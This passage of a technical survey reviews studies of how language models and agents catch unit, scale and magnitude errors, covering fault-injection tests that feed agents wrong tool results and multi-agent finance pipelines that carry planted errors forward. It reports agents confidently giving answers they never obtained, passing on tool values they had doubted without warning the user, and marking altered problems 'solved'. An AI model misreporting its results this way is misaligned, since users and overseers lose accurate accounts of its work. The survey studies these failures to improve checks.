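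If a model's answer changes when only the form of the numbers changes, at least one answer is wrong, so comparing the answers might serve as a self-check. Atta-Duncan tested this by asking 120 problems in three forms each. The three answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 trials, but in 121 of those the answer the method would have chosen was already right. Rewording the problems without changing the numbers produced only 15 disagreements. The models made too few errors on these problems to show how many the method could catch, but the false alarms alone would create a lot of extra work.

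### How the form of an answer affects a checker

Atta-Duncan's scoring program at first accepted only between 0.5% and 34.7% of the answers to the problems in scientific notation, depending on the model. It could read 1.494e4 but not 1.494 x 10^4, a more common notation for the same number, and the prompt had not told the models which to use. Converting one notation to the other raised the scores to between 88.6% and 99.6% and moved Mistral from the lowest score to the highest.

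The scoring program marked "3630 meters" wrong only because it had the correct answer for comparison, which a pipeline doesn't have. A pipeline validator that used the same rules to check only the form of an answer would reject a correct volume of 1.494 x 10^4 litres and accept an incorrect 3,630 metres of boards.

Edits that keep the meaning can also trigger false alerts when a program compares two texts. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) tested checks on translated manuals for farm machinery. A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught every planted number and unit error and raised alerts on only 0.8% of unmodified passages. But it also flagged 38% of edits that left the meaning unchanged, including every added thousands separator and every alternative spelling of a unit, such as N·m. The low alert rate on unmodified text therefore depended on consistent formatting, which a pipeline that collects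 numbers from many sources will not have. A language model without examples or special training performed close to chance, catching 19% of the planted errors while raising alerts at a rate of 19%. Over half of its answers to planted errors were not in the required form.

### Physics problems and financial statements

How common unit errors are depends on where the model finds the unit. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 520 mostly graduate-level problems in the physics of solids and liquids, and the best model got only about 29% right. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the errors of 17 models into eight types. It put 49 of roughly 6,500 classifications (0.8%) under units or dimensions, with between zero and six per model. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4o could have classified a power-of-ten mistake as a mathematical error. The low overall scores are also out of date.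 In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers and found that current models are close to the maximum on leading physics benchmarks.

Scale errors are much more common when models read company filings. *Show Your Work* (2026) gave questions about SEC filings to ten small open models. Of their 944 confident wrong answers, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit. Another 30% came from the wrong period or column, and 13% were about the wrong item. The models had to quote their evidence, and a program checked the quotation, but it could not detect a scale error because the quotation was genuine and contained the same digits as the answer.

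The two tests used different models and definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The contrast still makes sense, because a physics problem usually gives the unit next to the number, while a filing may give it only once, at the top of a table.

Models can also make errors when converting a result to the requested unit. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models full financial statements from Chinese companies, averaging about 16,000 tokens. One question asked for three figures in units of 10,000 yuan. A small model gave a company's working capital as −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16. The other two figures for that year were also about ten times too small, so any ratio between the three would look roughly right. Tong and colleagues use this case to illustrate a weakness of small models and do not report how often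 such errors occur.

Larger models did better on these statements but still made many errors of all kinds. Given the formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated 80% of single values correctly and 71% of complete tables, which contained about eight values on average. Tong and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of producing a table, but the scores alone don't support this, because one wrong value makes the whole table count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model would need to get about 96% of values right to get 71% of eight-value tables right, which is higher than Gemini's 80% on single values.

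Some evidence suggests that newer small models are better at assigning dimensions. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), models had to give the dimensions of physical quantities and could revise their answers after a check against reference records. Revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 points for GPT-5 mini, which made only isolated errors. In one task, all the initial dimensions were correct, but six trials failed because of the checker's corrections or the records it cited.

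### Continuing from a changed unit

An agent often has to finish a calculation that an earlier step began. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this by giving 13 models the first part of solutions to school maths problems. They altered the solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each, and compared each model's accuracy with and without the change.

In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes a day on eight days, and the model must find the total in hours. The original solution reaches 240 minutes and divides by 60. The altered solution reaches 14,400 seconds, so the model has to divide by 3,600 instead.

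Changed units lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2%, a drop of 8.6 points. Planted arithmetic errors, such as 42 + 14 = 54, lowered it by 18 points. Two small models, Ministral 3B (down 33 points) and GPT-4o mini (down 20), account for nearly half of the drop from changed units. The other 11 models lost 5.4 points on average.

The gap between the points lost to changed units and to arithmetic errors also comes mostly from weaker models. GPT 5.2 lost 8 points from changed units and 7 from arithmetic errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2 points from changed units and none from arithmetic errors. A strong model can find an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, but redoing the multiplication for Larry only confirms that 14,400 seconds is correct.

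The main limitation of the test is that every altered step was mathematically valid, so the experiment measured whether models kept track of the unit, not whether they noticed an error. Aravindan and Kejriwal also advise caution because many of the questions did not name a unit. For a question such as "How long will it take?", an answer in seconds can be correct even though the answer key is in minutes.

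The paper marks only the two largest of the 13 drops as statistically significant. Its criterion seems strict, since it excludes a 35-point drop from arithmetic errors. But with 100 problems, a drop of two or three points is only two or three more wrong answers, which could easily be chance.

### Noticing a wrong quantity

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find errors in financial documents. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, contains 973 mostly Chinese documents with 4,123 planted errors of 15 kinds. The researchers prompted each model to find all the errors and graded it mainly by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 48.3%. Two second-year finance students scored 63.6% on a sample of 100 documents.

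GPT-4o found a larger share of the errors than the students did in all three of the benchmark's main categories. It still did worse than they did because only 38% of its flags were right, compared with more than 80% of theirs. Among numerical errors, GPT-4o did much better on unit errors, with an F1 score of 81.1%, than on two other kinds.

| Kind of planted error | Share GPT-4o found | Share of its flags that were right |
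|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90% | 74% |
| Numbers that disagree between passages | 60% | 9% |
| Wrong calculation or total | 22% | 6% |
| All 15 kinds | 67% | 38% |

The unit errors were probably easier because many were visible in a single sentence. For example, one document gave the planned duration of a water project as 180 hours instead of 180 days. A magnitude error can be much harder to see. Another document put annual demand for artificial hip joints at 285,995 and listed the three types as 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042, but the last figure should have been 10,428. FinED-Bench counts this as a calculation error, a kind GPT-4o mostly missed, but a program that added up the three types would always catch it.

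A flag counted as correct only if the model also gave the right error type. For example, GPT-4o flagged "square meters per day" as wrong for a quantity of burned waste, but got no credit because it labeled this a format error. However, GPT-4o had generated the planted errors and helped filter them before experts reviewed them, which may have made them easier for it to detect.

He et al. ran the GPT models in May 2025, so these scores are well below what current models can do. They tested GPT-5, which is also old now, only on a small English set of 56 documents, where it scored 53.4%.

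The strongest current models do far better on a more focused task. *MedPhysBench* (2026) asked models to judge calculations from medical physics, which includes planning radiation treatment. Five models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, each detected at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the planted errors were large, so the test is better evidence about magnitude errors than about small errors.

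Half of the calculations in the test were wrong, but errors that reach a clinical check are rare. The next table applies the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate to other settings.

| Share of calculations that are wrong | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 96% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A model with fewer false alarms would do better, but the test is too small to show by how much. It had at most 150 correct calculations in each format, and even a model that flagged none of them could have an actual false-alarm rate of about 2%.

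Noticing an error helps a pipeline only if the model passes the warning to the next step. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, made 30 mechanics problems impossible by changing a given value or an assumption. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them about faulty problems. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the warning.

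*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 ordinary problems correctly in five attempts each, but also offered solutions to 29% of nonsensical ones. The classic nonsensical problem gives the number of animals on a ship and asks for the captain's age.

### Estimates as a plausibility check

A model can also check a number against its own estimate, but to do this it needs a realistic idea of how uncertain that estimate is. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, each with a range that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it only 65% of the time.

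If an agent checked values against such a range, it would flag 35% of correct values instead of 1%. Epstein and colleagues corrected the coverage to 99% by adjusting the ranges statistically, but wider ranges also let more errors through. The models date from 2025, and an agent may know more about the quantities in its own task than about those in the test.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models tend to make errors on the same estimation questions, which limits the benefit of combining their answers. Teams of spreadsheet inspectors had a similar problem. Two of the study's prompting methods resemble the checks described earlier. One started from a known quantity of the same kind, and the other took the geometric mean of a lower and an upper bound.

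Even well-chosen limits miss unit errors that produce believable values. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted errors in the kind of scientific data that programs collect from published papers. A range check raised no false alarms, but it caught only the 38% of unit errors that fell outside the plausible range. A system that combined it with other checks, including comparison between records, caught all the unit and scale errors, but 15% of its flags were false.

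### What single questions leave out

Most of these tests score each answer separately as right or wrong. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticizes this scoring for ignoring the size of errors. For the carpenter's boards, answers of 36.4 metres and 3,630 metres would both be marked wrong, though only the second would ruin a timber order.

The success rate for a long task is also hard to estimate from a score on single questions. If a model converts units correctly 99.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of getting all 50 conversions right in a 50-conversion task. However, Mistral's errors were not spread evenly, so a pipeline that only combined volumes would do much better than expected from the model's average score, and one that repeatedly multiplied lengths would do much worse.

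The questions also provide help that an agent may not have. Atta-Duncan's problems stated the unit of every quantity and the unit required for the answer. In FinED-Bench and MedPhysBench, the task was to look for errors. An agent in the middle of a task is trying to finish it rather than looking for errors. The broken-calculator study in the next section comes closer to testing that situation.

Some errors arise only when a model and the software around it work together. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs and a program converts them to a standard form. One graph showed the square of the required quantity, so the system had to take the square root once. Sometimes the model and the program both took it, and sometimes neither did because each step relied on the other. A correct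 reading could end up wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. Testing only the model's reading of the graph would not have exposed the error, because that reading was correct.

The developers now have the model return the plotted values and name the quantity, and the program does the conversion. This reduced the error for that graph to about 10%. They also added a range check before the conversion, in case the model had already converted the values. The check works well here because the squares of such small numbers are far below the normal range. Three papers triggered it. After correction, the results for two were within a factor of 1.6 of the right values, but the third was still wrong by a factor of about 2,500 because the model had misread the graph.

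## Experiments that give agents wrong tool results

Researchers can test whether an agent notices a wrong number in the middle of a task by altering a tool's result before the agent receives it and recording what the agent does next. This method is called fault injection, and engineers used it on conventional computer systems long before agents existed.

### How fault injection works

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a typical injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and requires no change to the agent's own software. The injector reads each call, forwards it to the real tool, alters the reply if the call was selected for a fault, and logs the result. The fault may be a reply that never arrives, or one with a few characters or words replaced. Researchers can also alter what the agent sends. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually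 Do* (2026) substitutes wrong inputs in a valid format and compares each run with a clean run of the same task.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out that after a tool returns a wrong result, later tool calls may reveal the correct value before the error has an effect, only afterward, or not at all. Two runs with the same fault and the same wrong answer can therefore reflect different weaknesses, because one agent may have seen the correct value and ignored it while the other never had a chance to see it.

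Faults also differ in how long they last. Many experiments corrupt only one reply, so an agent that repeats the call gets the correct value. Unit errors usually persist across calls. A tool that reports revenue in thousands of dollars without labeling the unit will do the same on the second call, and the agent may take the matching figures as confirmation.

### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or reversed the sign, so that 25 became 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than it was without a calculator.

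A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%. The researchers also tried a checklist that included checking whether the magnitude was correct. It worked better than the disclaimer for two models and worse for the other three.

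In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject each result, and half of the results were correct. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 classified 92% of the results correctly without a warning. The smaller models rejected many correct results when warned.

The models rejected an error more often when its digits looked very different from the correct ones. The numerical size of the error was a poor predictor of rejection. This could make magnitude errors hard to catch, because they often leave most of the digits unchanged. For example, reading 48200000 as 48200 removes three characters and makes the value 1,000 times too small, while reading 48200 as 37900 changes three characters but makes the value only 21% too low. A model that relies on how the digits look might reject these two errors equally often.

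All five models also rejected results far less often when the correct answer was above one million, as many company figures are. Models detected errors more easily in sums they could solve by themselves, although the larger models also rejected most errors in sums they had got wrong. The easiest error to detect was a reversed sign for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, a change of magnitude for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and a wrong last digit for Command-R+.

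*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested larger errors on 14 newer models. The models ran code to solve arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided the output by a factor of either up to 2 or between 2 and 101. The table shows how often the wrong value appeared in the final answer.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Repeated errors of up to 2× | Repeated errors of 2× to 101× |
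|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% |
| Average of 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% |

Larger errors were only slightly easier to catch. Arithmetic skill doesn't explain the differences between models, since Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini were about equally good without the tool. The average for large errors probably understates the risk from unit slips of the same size, because a unit slip keeps the sign. Half of the altered results also had the wrong sign, which made the models less likely to repeat them.

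Yang and colleagues found that models repeated a wrong result much more often when it came from a tool call than when the same output came from a user or appeared under a context heading. Sun and colleagues pasted their calculator's output into the prompt, so their test may understate how often the same models would repeat wrong results from a real tool call.

An agent can't check a fact it has looked up by recalculating it, as it could with a sum. When Yang and colleagues planted plausible false answers in web search results, the 14 models repeated 68% of them. They also repeated 37% of answers that contained an invented name or an implausible number or date. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, took only the search test and repeated about half of the plausible false answers. In some runs where the reasoning was available, the agent questioned the tool's result and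 mentioned the correct value, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

### Errors with and without a message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared explicit errors with silent ones in longer tasks. Six models worked through 24 tasks from an established benchmark, in settings such as a file system, a trading account and travel booking. A typical task took about seven tool calls. In each faulty run, one call timed out, named a tool that had disappeared, failed because of a renamed input, or returned a plausible wrong value. Including clean runs and repeats, there were 1,920 trials.

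A judging model then labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on one call, its result and the agent's next words. The model was not told whether a fault had occurred. Its labels matched a human's in 86% of the cases both labeled.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
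| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The rates for the three explicit faults were within half a percentage point of one another, although each fault called for a different response. The agent could notice any of the three by reading the error message. To notice a wrong value, it had to compare the value with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list.

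The 26.8% false alarm rate matters as much as the 58.8% detection rate for anyone who wants to use the agent's doubts to detect wrong results. If one result in 100 were wrong and both rates held, only about 2% of the results that the agent treated as a problem would be wrong.

The wrong values were also quite close to the right ones. Kraishan changed numbers by 20% to 60%, and in other cases dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Even a 60% increase is smaller than the error from reading pounds as kilograms. If a quantity's correct values have a standard deviation of 0.1 decades, limits at three standard deviations would catch a 60% increase only about 17% of the time. The paper gives one detection rate for all the silent faults together, so it provides no estimate of the detection rate for numbers that are wrong by a factor of 1,000.

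The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning and an ordinary variant from the same family. The reasoning variants treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. Yang and colleagues found a different pattern in arithmetic, where reasoning cut the larger Qwen model's rate of repeating small errors from 38% to 19%. These findings could both be true, because Kraishan's method counts a fault as unnoticed if the agent doesn't mention it, and a reasoning model may settle a doubt before it writes its reply. Three pairs of fairly small or old models are also too few to support a general rule.

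To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated environment, such as its files and bookings, with the state after a clean run by the same model. The states matched in 60.4% of runs with a silent fault. Two clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the faults appear to have done little damage. But this measure leaves out what the agent told the user. An agent can read a wrong balance and report it while leaving every file and booking correct, so the measure misses the main harm in tasks meant to produce a number.

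Kraishan also tried the simplest remedy with one pair of models, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompt included an added instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. Detection of silent faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### Warning the agent that tools can fail

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a test in which a longer warning worked much better for some models. ToolMaze has 400 tasks, most of which need 5 to 15 calls to simulated tools. Nine models attempted each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. Each fault was either explicit or silent, and either one-off or lasting. To recover, the agent had to repeat the call, switch to another tool or, if no alternative existed, stop and report the problem. With the warning, the average recovery rates were as follows.

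| | One-off fault | Lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Silent fault | 28% | 18% |

The warning was that tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data. It included instructions to consider whether each result had the necessary fields, sensible values and the right types, and to stop and explain if no tool could complete a step. The next table shows how often five of the models completed the whole task.

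| Model | No fault, no warning | One-off silent fault, no warning | One-off silent fault, with warning | Lasting silent fault, no warning | Lasting silent fault, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% | 9.00% | 34.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.00% | 25.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75% | 12.00% | 25.50% | 9.75% | 19.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 8.00% | 14.75% | 8.50% | 17.00% |
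| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50% | 9.50% | 9.25% | 7.25% | 9.00% |

Gemini gained 36.5 percentage points on one-off silent faults, while MiniMax lost a quarter of a point, or one task in 400. The warning did little harm on fault-free tasks, where Gemini's success rate fell by 2.5 points and MiniMax's by 1 point.

The low scores without a warning are surprising because the faults were meant to be obvious. Zhu and colleagues instructed a model to generate wrong results that could be detected with common sense or basic logic alone. Examples included a price of −$50, a percentage of 150, a city at −50 °C and a count of 10 for a list of two items. The agents' standard prompt may have contributed to the low scores. It required every fact to come from a tool and forbade the agent from replacing a tool's result with its own knowledge. The version with the warning kept this rule but gave the agent a reason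 to doubt a result.

### Why the same advice had different effects

Four experiments have now tested some form of the advice to check a tool's results.

| Experiment | Instruction | Typical fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Wrong digit, size or sign in a short sum | Accuracy up by 2 to 35 points with step-by-step reasoning |
| Yang and colleagues | Several prompts, including instructions to verify | Scaled arithmetic result, false search result or false summary | Models repeated fewer errors from all three tools |
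| Kraishan | Check briefly whether each result is as expected | Number off by 20–60%, or an item missing | No change |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail, what to look for and when to stop | Result that breaks common sense or logic | From no gain to 36.5 points on one-off silent faults, among the five models above |

The kind of fault is probably part of the explanation. Telling an agent to compare a result with its expectation helps only if that expectation is fairly precise. An agent can work out a short sum and recognize that a price can't be negative, but it usually can't detect that a share price or an account balance is 40% too high.

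The task and the wording also differed. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction loses its effect when the agent is also carrying out a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had only one result to consider. But the warning helped in ToolMaze, where tasks also involve a plan. That warning was more specific than Kraishan's line and told the agent what to do about a bad result. Kraishan's basic prompt already told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have encouraged them to continue with a doubtful value.

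The experiments also measured different things. Kraishan counted an agent's visible doubts, while Zhu and colleagues counted completed tasks. Some of the gain in ToolMaze could come from agents that already had doubts but didn't know they were allowed to stop.

The evidence is clearest for the effect of the model. In ToolMaze, Gemini and MiniMax received the same warning, tasks and faults, but when the faults were silent, the warning helped Gemini far more than MiniMax. The experiments differed from one another in model, task, warning wording and fault all at once, so their results can't show how much each factor contributed. A developer who adds such a warning therefore has to test it with the model they use and the kind of error they want to catch.

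### Repeating the call

A check often involves calling the tool again, and the second call may fix the problem even if the agent noticed nothing. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of noticing an error from the effect of calling the tool again. Agents answered questions about small tables, and a program altered a tool's results but left the table correct. In one example, the tool returned the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attached it to the wrong store. A range check could not catch this error, but checking the original rows would reveal it.

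Across 118 tasks, wrong tool results lowered the success rate of agents built on a GPT model by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the framework (the software that ran the agent). In a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 100% to 32% in one framework and from 97% to 62% in another. This gap may overstate how much the frameworks differ in caution, because agents called the affected tools at different rates and so did not all receive the same number of wrong results.

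Tao and Yin then compared three ways of using a second attempt. The agent started again with no new instructions, checked its first answer against the source data, or made the same check using a list of units, ranges and denominators. When only the first result was wrong, starting again worked well on its own because the second attempt could use correct data. Comparing the checklist only with a single attempt would therefore mistake the benefit of starting again for a benefit of the checklist. When the researchers corrupted later results as well, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer.

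*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar limit to retries when it tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 kinds of fault. The agents passed 184 of 200 runs with timeouts and other tool failures, but only 95 of 200 runs in which the tool returned out-of-date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. For the weakest agent, built on Llama 3.3, automatic retries raised passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, while passes on out-of-date data went from 4 to 3. Such small changes mean little, since the same agent passed 8 of the 10 server-error scenarios in one comparison and 5 in another.

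One scenario asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of about 1.43 billion. Three of the five agents presented the old figure as current. The error was hard to detect from the figure's size because it was only 15% too low, but the tool's reply included the year. A unit label would help in the same way if the agent reads it.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents faced nine kinds of fault in tasks with real files, a database and a local web server. In 6% to 26% of the faulty runs, the agent confidently gave an answer it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted bad data on first contact, before retrying anything, which supports checking a value as soon as it arrives, as Kraishan also recommends.

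### Finding bad data on request

Strong models can find many faults in data when a question directs them to the problem. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted problems in public tables of 1,000 rows and gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a Python tool to investigate. The models answered 83.8% of the questions about data quality correctly.

Some of these questions were hard, such as those that required finding rows whose values were plausible for the table as a whole but unusual given their other columns. An ordinary range check would miss those rows. Other questions included strong hints, such as one that asked which yes-or-no column marked the records for review.

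The 83.8% is well above the 58.8% of silent faults that Kraishan's agents noticed without a hint, but the gap can't be attributed to being asked alone, because Jia and colleagues also used much stronger models and different faults. Their score is also weak evidence about false alarms, because the researchers planted a fault in every table.

### Unit slips in long runs

No published experiment appears to plant unit errors or errors of exact powers of ten in a long agent run. Tao and Yin come closest on units, since their larger set of tasks includes a faulty unit conversion. But their numerical tables have at most 12 rows, and each attempt they compared was limited to ten steps. Yang and colleagues come closest on magnitude, with errors by factors of up to 101, but mostly in single calculations. ToolMaze has longer tasks, but its faults are violations of common sense and logic, and none of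 its nine categories is a wrong unit. The faults in AgentCheck and SleuthBench don't include unit errors either.

It is hard to predict from these results how well agents would catch a thousandfold error. Such an error can be as obvious as a negative price, as with the invented company's revenue of $201 per employee, or it can produce a believable total for a smaller company. Retrying would usually return the same error, and later steps might change the figure in ways that make the error harder to recognise.

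A direct test could remove the words "in thousands" from every reply of a financial tool, leave the correct unit in a second source, and score the agent's final figure. It would also need runs with unaltered replies to count false alarms. Some real tools could be used as they are. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools for agents, found one that returns a gene's activity level without specifying which of two common units applies.

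## Experiments that follow a wrong number from step to step

Once an agent accepts a wrong number, later steps build on it and may turn it into a growth rate or a sentence that no longer shows the original number. Several experiments have tracked this by planting an error early in a pipeline and examining the output of each later step. Their results help designers decide where to put a check.

### How a cost figure becomes a conclusion

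In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that reported on company finances. A researcher took figures from SEC filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer wrote these up in 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer looked for inconsistencies. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so none could look up a figure in the filing.

In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion but enters the pipeline as $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the previous year. The writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as soundly reasoned. The example's numbers imply a previous figure of about $65.7 billion. The correct figure of $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4%, so the report explains a cost increase that did not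 happen.

The experiment used 140 questions about filings. A program altered 346 figures in the researcher agent's output before the analyst agent received it, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined every agent's output. GPT-4o had to flag suspicious claims without seeing any source, and a program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

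| Output examined | GPT-4o found | Program found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handoff, where figures became changes and ratios. Part of the later decline may have happened simply because the writer left out some of the altered figures, so no detector could flag them. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with a different model and no checks, 92.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's text but only 65.9% were in the writer's.

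The paper also doesn't report how many correct figures GPT-4o flagged, so the model's false alarm rate is unknown. Four other models checked the researcher's output in the same way and found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts.

### Checking at the end or at every handoff

In a second experiment, the same altered figures went through three versions of the pipeline, all built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no check. In another, a program checked the final report. In the last, the program checked the text at each of the three handoffs and added a note with the correct figure for the next agent.

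| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison can't support this, because the end check only flagged errors in a finished report, and no later agent could fix them. The first two columns therefore describe two runs of the same pipeline, and the 2.3-point difference between them is probably due to chance. The 0.28 difference in quality is probably due to chance too, so it is hard to tell whether checking at every handoff lowered quality.

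A fairer test would let the end check correct the report or send it back. In the first experiment, the program found 67.1% of the altered figures at the last stage. An end check that corrected that share of the errors would have left far fewer than 58.4% in place, but it would also have had to recalculate the growth rates and rewrite the explanations based on them.

The checks flagged 75.4% of the altered figures at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. The paper concludes from the last rate that nearly 90% of errors cannot be recovered once they are part of a narrative. But the widths of its confidence intervals show that all three rates are shares of the original 346 figures, many of which were no longer in the text by the later handoffs. As a share of the figures still present, the detection rate falls much less steeply.

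| Handoff | Altered figures still in the text | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

The paper's formula underestimates how many errors survive. It multiplies the shares that escaped each check, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, to predict that 10.6% will survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding, reformatting and unit conversion. The formula also assumes that each check works independently of the others, but the second and third checks caught only five of the 85 figures that the first missed. As a result, 23.1% of the figures passed all three checks without a flag, more than twice the prediction. Since only 16.2% survived, some of the unflagged figures must have dropped out of the text.

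Repeating the same check therefore found few new errors, but it may have helped remove known ones. After the first check, 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's text, even though the analyst had received notes about most of them. After the second check, 24.6% were in the writer's text. The paper recommends investing in the first handoff before the others, but no version of the pipeline checked only that handoff, so the experiment didn't test this advice.

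Flagging an error also didn't guarantee a correct report. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not replace it. A program that already has the correct figure could insert it directly into the text instead of asking the next agent to do so.

Most deployed pipelines won't have the correct figure. The program in the experiment had the benchmark's answers and evidence and, for the detection test, the researcher's text from before the alteration. A real validator might have the filing, but it would need to find the right line, and matching digits would not expose a lost header. In 3.2% of cases, a scale mismatch kept the program that tracked the altered figures from finding them even at the start, because the log had a number such as 71200 where the text had $71.2B.

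None of these rates apply to magnitude errors, because the largest change to a dollar amount was 40%. A thousandfold error might be obvious in the raw figure, or it might cancel out in the first ratio the analyst calculates.

A raw figure is easier to match to its source than a sentence built on it. A program can compare $71.2 billion with one line of a filing, but to check an increase of 8.3%, it needs two figures and a calculation. The phrase "significant cost headwinds" contains no number to compare. This is a good reason to check a figure against its source before the pipeline calculates anything from it.

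### Errors that start later

Every error in that experiment entered at the first step, so a check there could help the most. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step damaged the final answer most, followed by faults in the first step, then faults in the middle. Later steps often repaired a middle step's mistake, but no step came after the last one to repair its mistakes. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable.

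Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first when the budget is tight. This is compatible with the argument for checking early, because they measured how much damage an error does, while Singh and Pawar measured how easily a later check finds an early error. Ro and colleagues tested small models on reasoning, maths and programming tasks, so the ranking may differ for stronger models that handle financial figures. But checking the last step matters in any pipeline, because a check on incoming figures can't catch a mistake in the final calculation.

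A pipeline has to choose between the two places mainly when the checker is a language model. Ro and colleagues found that one such check could multiply the cost of a step by up to 53. The number-matching program in the four-agent pipeline added about 0.9 seconds for all three checks, which is fast enough to run it everywhere.

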